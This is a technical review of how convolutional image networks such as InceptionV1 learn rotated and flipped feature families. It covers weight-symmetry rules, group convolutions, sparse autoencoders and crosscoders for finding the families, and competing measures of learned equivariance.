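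The weights between curve detectors also have a spatial pattern. Early curve detectors in mixed3a feed the full curve detectors of mixed3b through 5x5 kernels. An early detector excites the later detector of the same orientation along that detector's curve, and inhibits the later detector of the opposite orientation along its curve. From one later detector to the next, the sources of excitation and inhibition shift by one orientation and the spatial patterns rotate with them. If two detectors differ slightly in angle, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the curve where the two are better aligned.

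The connection from colour contrast units to line detectors involves two transformations, rotation and hue. A horizontal line is more likely to be a real edge if the colours above and below it differ, and less likely if the colour changes along it. So a contrast between the upper and lower sides excites the horizontal line detector, and a contrast between left and right inhibits it. These effects are reversed for the vertical line detector. Contrasts of all hues have these effects, so the circuit is equivariant→equivariant for rotation but equivariant→invariant for hue.

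Olah and colleagues chose these examples for their clarity. They selected curve detectors with clean weights and hue units with simple connections. Some other hue units respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights. The examples show that the symmetry exists in InceptionV1, but not how closely an average family follows it.

### The rule behind the three kinds

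One equation covers all of these circuits. Let a be a unit in one layer and b a unit in the next. Write T(a) for the unit that responds to the transformed image as a did to the original, and T(b) likewise. The weights are symmetric if

W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b))

for every pair. Two pairs of units that stand in the same relation to each other then have the same weight.

For example, each layer might have four units, for the orientations 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each unit excites the unit with the same orientation in a later layer and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation.

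| | From 0° | From 90° | From 180° | From 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 0° | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| To 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| To 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| To 270° | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front, as the rule requires when T is a quarter turn. If the earlier responses are (1, 0, 0, 0), the sums are (1, 0, −1, 0), and after ReLU the later responses are (1, 0, 0, 0). Rotating the image by a quarter turn changes the input to (0, 1, 0, 0). The sums become (0, 1, 0, −1) and the responses (0, 1, 0, 0), which is the first output shifted by one place. The same happens when several responses are nonzero. The input (1, 0.4, 0.3, 0) gives the sums (0.7, 0.4, −0.7, −0.4) and the output (0.7, 0.4, 0, 0). The shifted input (0, 1, 0.4, 0.3) gives the output (0, 0.7, 0.4, 0).

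The general proof takes a few lines. Let x(a) be the response of unit a to the original image and x′(a) its response to the transformed one. The earlier layer is equivariant, so x′(T(a)) = x(a). Before ReLU, the later unit T(b) receives

y′(T(b)) = Σ W(T(a)→T(b)) x′(T(a)),

summed over all a. As a runs through the earlier layer, T(a) also runs through it and reaches every unit exactly once, so no input is missing from the sum. By the rule, the weight in each term equals W(a→b), and by the equivariance of the earlier layer, the response equals x(a). The sum is therefore Σ W(a→b) x(a), which is y(b), the value b received for the original image. ReLU treats each unit separately and in the same way, so equal sums give equal responses. The later layer is then equivariant as well, and the argument can start again for the layer after it.

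In a convolutional layer, each weight in this argument is a kernel, and the kernel has to rotate too. If d is a position in the kernel relative to its centre and R turns positions by the same angle as the image, the full rule is

W(a→b, d) = W(T(a)→T(b), Rd).

T(a) affects T(b) from the rotated position as strongly as a affects b from the original one. Each entry in the table above stands for a small grid of weights, and the grid turns by 90 degrees with each step down a diagonal.

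The first two kinds of circuit are special cases of this rule. If the earlier unit is invariant, T(a) = a, and a single input connects to the members of the later family through rotated versions of one kernel, as in the high-low frequency detectors. If the later unit is invariant, T(b) = b, and the members of the earlier family connect to a single unit through rotated versions of one kernel, as in the circle detectors. If both are invariant, the kernel must be the same after every rotation. A 1x1 convolution can't produce oriented units from unoriented inputs, because its kernel has only one position and rotating it changes nothing.

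The same rule explains partial symmetries. A half turn leaves a vertical boundary detector unchanged but swaps the high-low frequency detector for "fine on the left" with the one for "fine on the right". The rule therefore requires both to excite the boundary detector equally, and in unit 345 they approximately do. For the same reason, a line detector has to respond the same way to red above cyan and cyan above red.

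Besides matching weights, the proof requires all members of a family to have the same bias, the constant each unit adds to its sum. It also requires the operation after the sum to act on each unit separately. ReLU does this, but InceptionV1 also uses local response normalization twice among its first layers. This operation divides each response by an amount that depends on the neighbouring channels in the list, so moving responses from one channel to another can change the result.

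For branches with 1x1 reductions, the weights that researchers display are products that leave out a ReLU. These products can obey the rule even if the reduced channels don't form families themselves, and the omitted ReLU can then disturb the symmetry. Displayed weights that follow the rule are therefore good evidence for approximate equivariance, but proving it also requires measuring the responses.

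A researcher who tests the family only with single clean curves can also miss small violations of equivariance. Suppose the weight from 270° to 90° in the table is −0.5 instead of −1. When only one input is active, the outputs after ReLU are still all correct, because the 270° input gives the 90° unit a negative sum with either weight. The error appears when opposite orientations are active together. For (1, 0, 1, 0) all four outputs are 0, but for the rotated input (0, 1, 0, 1) the 90° unit gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

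The rule greatly reduces what there is to understand. Ten early and ten late curve detectors are connected by 100 kernels, and if both families were perfect, ten of those kernels would determine the rest. Researchers have used this understanding to build curve detectors by hand. Olah's talk describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these detectors with the natural ones on artificial curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations.

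### Networks that enforce the rule

A designer can impose this symmetry instead of leaving training to discover it. Ordinary convolution imposes it for shifts, because the weight between two units depends only on their relative position. The idea of imposing other symmetries came partly from looking at trained networks. Researchers have studied the first layer most, because its weights apply directly to pixels and the copies that remain in a convolutional network are easy to see there.

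Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011), in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, addressed the same kind of redundancy in sparse coding, a method that approximates each image as a sum of a few elements from a learned dictionary. Most elements in such dictionaries are edge filters at different positions, scales and angles, and the method has to learn each one separately. Bergstra and his colleagues replaced the dictionary with a single learned filter and generated the other elements by stretching, rotating and shifting it. Trained on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, the filter became a Gabor filter. For many settings, the model needed half as many elements per image as ordinary sparse coding to reach the same error. The comparison somewhat favoured the new model, because 5,000 images were too few for the ordinary dictionaries, and many elements of the larger ones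 were copies of training images. But this need for more data was the inefficiency the paper set out to show, and a hundred images were more than enough to learn the single filter. However, the researchers had to specify the transformations in advance, and the model had only one layer.

Cohen and Welling extended the principle to deep networks with group convolution. Their feature maps have a value for every member of a group, for example for every combination of a shift and a quarter turn, instead of only for every position. For one input channel and one output channel, the layer computes

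F(g) = Σ f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h),

summed over all members h of the group. Here f is the input, ψ is the learned filter, and g⁻¹ undoes g. The weight that connects h to g depends only on g⁻¹h, which is the transformation that leads from g to h. If some u transforms the whole image, g becomes ug and h becomes uh. Then (ug)⁻¹(uh) = g⁻¹u⁻¹uh = g⁻¹h, so the weight is the same as before. This is the rule W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)), which now holds by construction. In the example with four orientations, g⁻¹h is the difference between two angles, and ψ is 1 for a difference of 0 degrees, −1 for 180 degrees and 0 for the other two. If the group contains only shifts, as *HexaConv* (2018) points out, the formula reduces to ordinary convolution.

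The program stores one template per family, generates the rotated versions, and runs an ordinary convolution with the enlarged set. From the second layer on, rotating a template means turning each of its spatial grids and moving it to the next orientation channel, as in the curve circuit. This is easy to get wrong. Olah and colleagues mention conversations in 2012 in which people made mistakes at the whiteboard about how rotated and shifted features should interact, because they were reasoning without group convolutions.

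The converse also holds. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) discusses a 2018 theorem by Kondor and Trivedi that a network is equivariant to a group if and only if it has a convolutional structure for that group. So if a family in an ordinary network were exactly equivariant, its weights would have to have this structure. The natural circuits are only approximately equivariant, but the theorem makes their resemblance to designed circuits less surprising.

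Cohen and Welling tested how much the constraint helps. On a set of randomly rotated handwritten digits, an ordinary network with seven layers and 20 channels per layer had an error of 5.03%. They then replaced its convolutions with group convolutions for quarter turns. Each template in the new network needs weights for four orientations of every input, so they halved the number of templates to keep the number of weights about the same. This left ten templates per layer, which give 40 maps in their four orientations. The error fell to 2.28%.

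A third version took the maximum over the four orientations after every layer, which made each layer's features invariant. Its error was 3.21%, lower than the ordinary network's but clearly higher than that of the version that kept the orientations until the end. This supports Cohen and Welling's preference for equivariant over invariant features. It also fits the dog-head circuit, which keeps the two directions separate until a late stage.

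The constraint also helped on CIFAR-10, where objects are usually upright. Building in quarter turns and mirror flips reduced the error of a 44-layer residual network from 9.45% to 6.46%. The gain was smaller, from 5.61% to 4.94%, when the training data included flipped and slightly shifted images. Built-in rotation can thus help even if the task has no full rotational symmetry, perhaps because edges and textures occur at all angles even when the objects are upright.

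Later designs cover many other groups. *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (2018) classifies networks for rotations on hexagonal grids, any number of evenly spaced rotations in the plane, changes of scale, and rotations of a sphere. *RotaTouille* (2025) presents a network for closed outlines that is equivariant to rotation and to which edge point is listed first.

### A model with sixteen forced rotations

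Natural equivariance resembles the designed kind, which raises the question of whether a network built to be equivariant learns the same families that ordinary networks form by themselves. Olah and colleagues trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 on ImageNet, forcing half of its units to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation.

In mixed3b, Olah and colleagues found counterparts to many of InceptionV1's large rotated families, including detectors for curves, boundaries, "divots" (sharp curves that stick out) and fur that parts in a particular direction. They consider this a successful and non-trivial prediction. Qualitative researchers always risk seeing the patterns they want to see, but here Olah and colleagues used their account of one network to predict what they would find in another.

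The architecture guarantees the copies, so only the templates that training filled in count as evidence. Curve detectors were the safest prediction, since they also appear in networks that differ more from InceptionV1 than this model does. Divots and parting fur are more informative because they are more specific. But Olah and colleagues looked for counterparts to families they already knew and judged the matches by eye, mostly from visualizations. A stricter test would be to show both networks the same images and check whether the matched units respond to the same ones.

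The model's accuracy on test images was also, in their word, "abysmal". They attribute this to the lack of any tuning, which is plausible given Cohen and Welling's results with smaller groups. These templates still formed, but the experiment cannot show whether a good classifier with 16 forced rotations would use the same features, or whether the constraint itself was partly responsible for the low accuracy.

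Forcing every oriented feature to have the same number of copies also differs from what InceptionV1 does. If a line template has 16 copies, for example, only eight are distinct. An ordinary network can avoid the duplicates and use those units for something else. Olah and colleagues suggest that the kinds of equivariance that form naturally in each layer could help designers choose which kinds to build into that layer.

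For interpretability, the main attraction of a designed network is that its families are known from the start, because the program that builds the model specifies which units are copies of which. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues had to identify the families by going through the units one by one.

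## Can the families be found without picking neurons by hand?

Olah and colleagues searched for families by eye, and one member of the team selected the examples for the article. Searching and selecting this way favours families whose members are clean and easy to recognize. It also misses any feature that no single unit represents, and superposition makes such features likely. When a family of curve detectors has a gap at some angle, the network may lack a feature for that angle or may spread it over several units that mostly respond to other things.

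### Curve detectors between the units

Gorton investigated the gaps with sparse autoencoders trained on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large ones more often. To save computation, the autoencoders for the two Inception blocks each covered a single branch: the 128 units of the 3x3 branch in mixed3a, and the 96 units of the 5x5 branch in mixed3b, where the curve detectors are concentrated. These autoencoders had eight directions per unit, for totals of 1,024 and 768.

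Gorton then measured how the units and the new features of mixed3b respond to artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded most strongly to curves in several of the gaps left by those units.

An invented example shows how a combination of units can do this. One unit responds with 1, 0.8 and 0.2 to curves at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, and another responds with 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The sums are 1.2, 1.6 and 1.2. A feature that adds the two responses, subtracts 1.2 and applies ReLU gives 0, 0.4 and 0, so it detects only the curve at 20 degrees. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder performs this kind of calculation. A recovered detector is therefore ambiguous, because the network may treat curves at 20 degrees as a separate feature, or the autoencoder may have constructed that feature from two broad, overlapping responses.

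The autoencoders also split units with mixed responses into separate features. Unit 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, more strongly when there is fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature at the same orientation. It split unit 44 of conv2d1, which earlier researchers could not classify, into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters.

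Unit 359 of mixed3b is a "double curve" detector, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the maximum response of the double-curve feature fell, while the maximum responses of the two single-curve features grew. A higher penalty tends to shrink all responses, so this growth suggests that the single-curve features were replacing the third. But this is evidence about the sparsest description of the unit, and the network might still use the two curves together.

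Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and presents examples without measuring how typical they are. An autoencoder trained on one branch can't recover features that are spread across branches, and in later experiments Gorton found more of these features than expected.

### How a group crosscoder works

An ordinary sparse autoencoder produces a list of features without indicating which ones are copies of each other, so a researcher still has to sort them into families. Gorton's second method, the group crosscoder, is designed to automate the sorting. It adapts the crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of several layers or models from one shared set of features. In a group crosscoder, the activations come from transformed versions of the same image.

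Gorton ran InceptionV1 on 32 versions of each image, using 16 rotations, each with and without a flip. For each chosen point in the image, Gorton recorded the activations of mixed3b at the matching position in every version. The points all lie inside a circle, to avoid disturbances at the edges of the rotated images. The layer has 480 units, so the activations for one point form a vector x of 32 × 480 = 15,360 numbers.

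The encoder receives only the first block, x₀, which comes from the untransformed image. It computes the strengths of the features as

f(x₀) = ReLU(Wₑx₀ + bₑ),

and the decoder then predicts all 32 blocks from these strengths:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + ….

Each dictionary vector d has 15,360 numbers too. For a curve feature, the first block of d shows which units respond to the original curve, the second shows which respond when it is rotated by 22.5 degrees, and so on. Since the encoder uses only the original image, feature visualization works as it does for an ordinary autoencoder.

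Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x₀) ‖dᵢ‖

over the data. The first term measures the error of the prediction for all 32 versions together. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the dictionary vector, the model could avoid the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every vector, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

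If two features are rotated copies of each other, their dictionary vectors contain the same blocks in a different order. For example, using a smaller group of four quarter turns, suppose a layer has four curve units, one for each orientation. Feature A responds to curves at 0 degrees and feature B to curves at 90 degrees.

| Image turned by | Block of A | Block of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
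| 90° | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 270° | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

The two vectors have nothing in common when compared row by row. But B becomes identical to A if its last block moves to the top and the others move down, with the numbers inside each block kept in the same order.

To apply a rotation to a feature, Gorton therefore shifts its blocks in a circle, separately for the flipped and unflipped versions. The similarity of two features is the best match over all members of the group:

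Sᵢⱼ = max cos(dᵢ, g(dⱼ)), taken over all g.

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the example, the similarity of A and B is 0 without a shift, and the maximum is 1.

Flips are more complicated, because rotating a flipped image anticlockwise gives the same result as rotating the original clockwise and then flipping it. With four rotations e, r, r², r³ and their flipped versions s, sr, sr², sr³, a flip should produce the order

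s, sr³, sr², sr, e, r³, r², r.

A flip swaps the two halves and, within each half, reverses the order of the blocks after the first. The recipe in Gorton's paper reverses only the second half. Two flips should restore the original order, but applying this recipe twice does not. If the program follows the recipe as printed, it may miss some mirror-image pairs, such as S-curves. The curve and line families don't depend on this step, since rotations already cover their mirror images.

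### The clusters in mixed3b

Gorton computed the similarity for all pairs of features and plotted the result with UMAP, which arranges high-dimensional data on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The features formed distinct clusters that largely matched the families people had already proposed for the layer. Some clusters had an internal order. For example, the features in the cluster for divots and corners ranged from angular to curved.

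The blocks within a single feature also show its symmetry. In the example with four rotations, all blocks of feature A differ, so A repeats only after a full turn. In a layer with one unit for horizontal lines and one for vertical lines, a line feature would have the blocks (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), which repeat after a half turn. Gorton compared every block of a feature with every other and found that curves and lines in mixed3b differ in this way. This is the paper's firmest result because the loss does not specify which features should have which symmetry.

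The evidence from the clusters is weaker. Gorton judged the match with the known families from the plot, without a numerical score, and UMAP can make groups look more separate than they are. Gorton also reports that the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder form less distinct families, but that plot used plain cosine similarity, without the maximum over the group. Rotated copies count as dissimilar under that measure, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement comes from the new model or only from the new measure. Gorton had earlier tried recording how each feature of an ordinary autoencoder responded to all versions of many images, and then permuting those responses. That method could help settle the question, but Gorton includes no results from it.

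The experiment covers one layer of one network. A researcher also has to choose the group of transformations in advance, instead of choosing the units. Rotations and flips alone give no basis for matching a detector for green inside purple with one for orange inside blue. Gorton suggests adding changes of hue or scale. Evenly spaced hue shifts would fit the method directly because they form a circle, as rotations do. Changes of scale do not form a circle, so their blocks could not simply shift in one.

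### Building the symmetry into the autoencoder

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, use group crosscoders as one of their baselines and criticize how they grow with the group. For a layer as wide as mixed3b, a dictionary of 3,840 features and 32 transformations would need about 59 million numbers. Erdogan and Lucic instead store each feature once and learn how a transformation changes the activations as a whole. If a(x) is the activation vector for image x, they fit a matrix M such that

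a(x turned p times) ≈ Mᵖ a(x).

One matrix, M, produces the copies of a feature d as Md, M²d and M³d, and a second matrix handles flips. The same layer would need about 2.3 million numbers, whatever the size of the group. The autoencoder is trained separately so that its features have nearly the same strengths for every version of an image.

A single matrix, M, captured the effect of quarter turns well. In a small convolutional network trained on drawn shapes, M explained 99.3% of the variation in the activations of rotated images, compared with 17.6% for the assumption that rotation changes nothing. For a model of blood cells, the figures were 88.3% and 77.7%. The equivariant autoencoders also produced more useful features than an ordinary autoencoder of the same width. Classifiers that used only four features to detect a shape in any orientation scored 0.73 to 0.75 out of 1 with the equivariant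 autoencoders and 0.66 with the ordinary one.

These experiments support the use of known symmetries, but they don't replicate Gorton's clusters. Erdogan and Lucic did not study InceptionV1, and they tested only quarter turns and flips on real networks. Their method also gives every feature a full set of copies by design, so it can't show which families a network has formed.

### Ten detectors or one continuous feature?

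The recovered curve detectors are also hard to interpret because orientation is continuous. If a layer represents curves at every angle, an autoencoder with more directions can split them into narrower and narrower ranges of angles, and each range will look like another missing detector.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data consisting of points on a circle. The loss kept falling as the number of directions rose into the dozens, with each direction covering a shorter arc. In an autoencoder with 7,680 directions for mixed3b, many directions had an almost identical neighbour. These directions could be dividing up a continuous family in the same way, or they could be accidental duplicates, which the penalty does little to discourage.

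There is also evidence against slicing. When the artificial points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be weakly or strongly present, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from more directions after about two per dimension, or four for a circle in a plane. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and leave open how much real autoencoders slice. Until that is known, the number of curve features an autoencoder finds is poor evidence of how many the network has.

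In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the separate curve detectors are fragments of one feature. Their block-sparse featurizer replaces single directions with blocks of several directions and encourages most blocks, rather than most individual directions, to be inactive. On artificial data made by adding together circles, spheres and similar shapes, individual blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. This test favours the new method because the data had exactly the structure the method assumes.

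In InceptionV1, a single block of 16 directions responds to curves at all orientations. As a curve's angle θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the activations traces a closed loop. Fel and colleagues decompose the loop into harmonics, which are pairs of coordinates that vary as cos ωθ and sin ωθ for ω = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first three harmonics account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation.

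Turning a curve by an angle φ rotates the pair for harmonic ω by ωφ, so a half turn reverses the first pair but returns the second to where it started. Fel and colleagues explain that some families repeat after 180 degrees because their units draw on the second harmonic. The double-curve detector may work the same way, since a unit that depends mainly on the second harmonic would respond to curves in opposite orientations. Its double response might then be part of how the layer represents angles rather than a mixture of two unrelated features, though neither Gorton nor Fel and colleagues test this.

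The harmonics are equivariant without being copies, like two units that measure brightness gradients in different directions. But this description doesn't refute the older one, because the responses of ten overlapping curve detectors also trace a closed loop as a curve rotates. That loop fits into ten dimensions, and narrow detectors produce several harmonics. Fel and colleagues report that the harmonics they found are far from random, but this doesn't show which description is right. The weights into later layers would be better evidence, since they show which combinations of units the network uses. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, also notes that a group of ordinary autoencoder features can together reconstruct a curved shape that no single feature covers.

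In both descriptions, mixed3b represents curves at angles where no unit has its peak. It is less clear whether block-sparse featurizers could replace the search for families. Fel and colleagues chose the curve detectors as a test because they already knew what the block should contain, and they did not use the method to list the other families in the layer.

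## How much equivariance do networks learn, and what increases it?

The families in InceptionV1 show that a network can learn rotated and flipped copies of a feature, but not how much of a typical layer consists of copies, or whether other training data or a smaller network would lead to more of them. To find out, researchers need a score that a program can compute for any layer, and several groups have proposed one since 2014. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because the scores make different assumptions about how a hidden layer should change when the image rotates.

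### Finding a partner for each channel

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, set out to automate the manual work of Olah and colleagues. Let X be an image, T a quarter turn and f_c(X) the map of channel c. The program computes f_c(TX), the channel's map for the rotated image, and compares it with the rotated original map of every channel c′ in the layer. The best match is the channel's equivariance score:

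E(c) = max S(f_c(TX), T f_c′(X)), taken over all c′,

where S measures similarity. An invariance score compares the channel only with its own rotated map. Averaging over all channels gives two scores for the layer.

The four edge detectors in the earlier example respond to edges that are bright on the right, at the top, on the left and at the bottom. After the image is turned a quarter turn anticlockwise, the "top" detector produces the rotated map of the "right" detector, so its equivariance score is 1. Its invariance score is lower because its own original map marked different edges. A channel with a round kernel scores 1 on both. High equivariance with low invariance therefore indicates rotated copies of a feature in separate channels.

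Earlier studies mostly used cosine similarity for S, which depends on the average level of the maps. For example, two maps with the values 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding 1 to every value raises it to 0.9, although the patterns are no more alike. The correlation, which subtracts each map's mean first, is 0 in both cases. The difference matters when comparing layers, because the average activation varies with depth. In a 44-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the cosine scores rose and fell with the average activation (a correlation of 0.63), while the scores based on correlation barely did (0.11).

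Bruintjes and colleagues checked the method on two small networks with hand-made kernels. One had round kernels, and the other had round kernels with corners cut off so that they were rotations of each other. Both received the scores they should. (The printed formula for invariance leaves the original map unrotated, but a network with round kernels would not then score perfectly, so the program presumably rotates it.)

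The score can overstate how equivariant a layer is. Several channels can share the same best partner, so a high average does not prove that the layer divides into complete families, and the best of several hundred matches will be fairly good by chance. The score can also be too low, because the method handles only rotations that map the pixel grid onto itself and so can miss part of a real family. For example, a quarter turn does not map ten evenly spaced curve detectors exactly onto one another, so even a perfect family of ten would score below 1.

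### Copies are commoner than symmetric channels

Bruintjes and colleagues scored six ImageNet classifiers for equivariance and invariance on 2,000 photographs. Four are convolutional: EfficientNet-B6, EfficientNet-B7, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-V3, a successor of InceptionV1. The other two, Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, cut the image into patches and repeatedly combine information from all of them. For rotation, all six scored higher on equivariance than on invariance in their early layers, and the gap was smaller in late layers. Inception-V3 and ResNeXt-101 had the highest rotation scores before the final pooling.

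This agrees with what Olah and colleagues found by eye, including that rotated copies decline with depth. For shifts of the image, however, the two scores were identical in every model. None of the networks used separate channels for different positions, which is expected because each channel already covers the whole image.

Why should a network learn rotated copies if the photographs are upright? One possible answer is that the task demands some tolerance to rotation. Bruintjes and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits, using the ordinary seven-layer network that Cohen and Welling had compared with their own. They left out 0, 1, 6 and 8, because an upside-down 8, for example, still looks like an 8. They then trained the network on three versions of the remaining six digits:

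- upright digits;
- digits turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees, where the network has to name the digit whatever its angle;
- the same rotated digits, where the network has to name both digit and angle, which makes 24 classes.

Three training runs per version gave similar results. Rotation scores fell with depth, and the versions did not differ noticeably until the late layers. In the early and middle layers, equivariance was much higher than invariance, even when the network was trained only on upright digits.

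So the early layers can form rotated copies even when the task doesn't involve rotation. This is probably because upright digits already contain strokes at many angles, and the early layers have to detect all of them. However, the experiment did not vary the strokes, and it had no untrained network for comparison. Random kernels also have best matches, so part of the early layers' scores may be due to chance.

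### Tests that rotate each channel in place

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, 2022) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten designed to be equivariant to 45-degree rotations, all on randomly rotated digits. All twenty networks classified more than 98% of the test digits correctly. At each layer, they compared each channel's map for the rotated image with its map for the original image, rotated by the same angle. Apart from a small jump at the start, training did not increase this kind of equivariance in the ordinary networks, although their final representations and outputs became more invariant. They concluded that ordinary networks do not learn equivariance layer by layer, at least not in this simple form, and that the last layers produce the invariance.

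The qualification matters because even a perfectly equivariant family fails the test. When a quarter turn changes the responses of the four edge detectors from 3, 0, 0, 0 to 0, 3, 0, 0, a test that rotates each channel in place compares the new responses with 3, 0, 0, 0 and records an error in two of the four units. Kvinge and colleagues found that individual channels did not become symmetric, which fits the low invariance scores that Bruintjes and colleagues measured in early layers.

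Kvinge and colleagues were aware of the problem and looked for rotated copies separately. They trained versions of AlexNet on digits, with and without random rotation. For each randomly chosen kernel, they searched the layer's other filters for the closest match after rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees. The distance to that match was zero in a version with built-in rotations. In the ordinary versions it was above zero and hardly changed during training, except in a network pretrained on ImageNet, where it rose slightly.

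They call this preliminary and do not claim to have ruled out copies. No natural family would reach a distance of zero, since natural copies are inexact and do not have to be 90 degrees apart. The distance also depends on the size of the weights, so it can rise while the patterns become more alike. Still, training on rotated digits did not lower the distance, which should have dropped if the training had produced many close copies.

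Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, use very small transformations. Write R_θ for a rotation by the angle θ. Rotate the image x by θ, apply the layer f, and rotate the result back. If the layer is equivariant in the simple sense, the outcome does not depend on θ. The Lie derivative is the rate at which it changes at θ = 0:

Lf(x) = d/dθ [R₋θ f(R_θ x)].

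The "local equivariance error" is the average squared length of the derivative, divided by the number of outputs. If the outputs are class scores, they don't need to be rotated back. The derivative obeys a chain rule, so a network's total error can be split into contributions from each layer.

The split showed that much of the error comes from aliasing, which occurs when a grid is too coarse for the pattern on it. A wave with seven cycles, sampled at eight points, gives the same eight values as a wave with one cycle. If the original wave moves right by 1/56 of the image's width, the sampled one moves left by a full grid point. Measures that shift images only by whole pixels miss this error. Reducing the resolution of a map causes aliasing, and so do functions such as ReLU, whose sharp corners create fine patterns. In a ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts,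 rotations and changes of scale, which suggests a common cause.

For hidden layers, however, Gruver and colleagues also assume that each map rotates in place. Turning an image by one degree moves a little of the response from one curve detector to the next, and the Lie derivative counts that as an error. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, show how misleading this can be. They applied a version of the error that divides by the size of the features to networks that process sets of points. A network with exact rotational equivariance had an error of 1.00, while an untrained one had an error of 0.25 because its features hardly responded to the input, rotated or not.

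### Leaving the hidden transformation open

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, instead learn how a hidden layer changes by fitting a linear map to examples, as Erdogan and Lucic later did with their matrix M. If a layer consists of rotated copies, the map exchanges channels, and no one has to know in advance which ones. But the map can also mix channels freely, so a good fit does not show that a layer has copies. For example, a linear map fits raw pixels perfectly, because a quarter turn only reorders them.

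Schlesinger and colleagues avoid the fitting. Their method, based on a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA), starts from a table K that lists how similar a layer's activations are for every pair of images. They make a second table, K′, for the rotated images, and centre both. The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ K′ᵢⱼ²).

If rotating the images only reorders the channels, or applies the same rotation to every activation vector, the similarity between each pair of images stays the same and the score is 1. A score of 1 is therefore necessary for this kind of equivariance but does not prove it.

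Schlesinger and colleagues tried an assumption-free measure in a small experiment. They ran all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4x4 pixels through two filters and calculated how well the output for an image determines the output for its rotated version, on a scale from 0 to 1. A round filter scored 1 for every rotation. A filter for vertical edges scored 0.195 for quarter turns but 1 for a half turn, which reverses the sign of its output. A test that rotated the map in place would have reported a large error for the half turn. This calculation does not work for real layers because almost every image produces a different output, so any two outputs seem to determine each other, a problem CKA avoids.

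| Measure | Change it allows in a hidden layer | Rotated copies in separate channels |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison in place | Each map rotates | Count as errors |
| Lie derivative | Each map rotates by a tiny angle | Count as errors |
| Channel matching | Each map rotates and may change channels | Found, for quarter turns |
| Fitted linear map | Any linear map | Allowed, but not singled out |
| CKA | Any rotation or reflection of the activation space | Allowed, but not singled out |

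SEIS, the 2026 score that was about 0.95 in the early layers of a ResNet-18, belongs near the top of the table. Schlesinger and colleagues found that it detects a rotation of the maps but counts an exchange of channels as lost information. Its high values for early layers are therefore poor evidence of families, and only channel matching tests for copies directly.

### Augmentation, width and size

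Data augmentation means training on altered versions of the images as well as the originals. Bruintjes and colleagues trained the 44-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with each of four kinds of augmentation separately and measured its response to diagonal shifts of 1 to 16 pixels. Random crops, which move the object within the frame, and RandAugment, a random mixture of standard alterations, raised the scores in the middle and late layers. Mirror flips had no clear effect, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, lowered the score in the middle layers.

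Equivariance and invariance were again the same for every augmentation, so these effects occurred within single channels. Crop augmentation seems to restore some of the shift equivariance that convolution loses because of borders and reductions in resolution. The experiment doesn't show whether augmentation creates families.

Schlesinger and colleagues studied rotation, with ten runs for each combination of task and network. Augmentation raised the last layer's CKA on most tasks, but not on colouring black-and-white photographs, perhaps because colour depends more on texture than on position. CKA also does not specifically measure copies of the same feature, and the only search for such copies, in AlexNet, found no increase in them.

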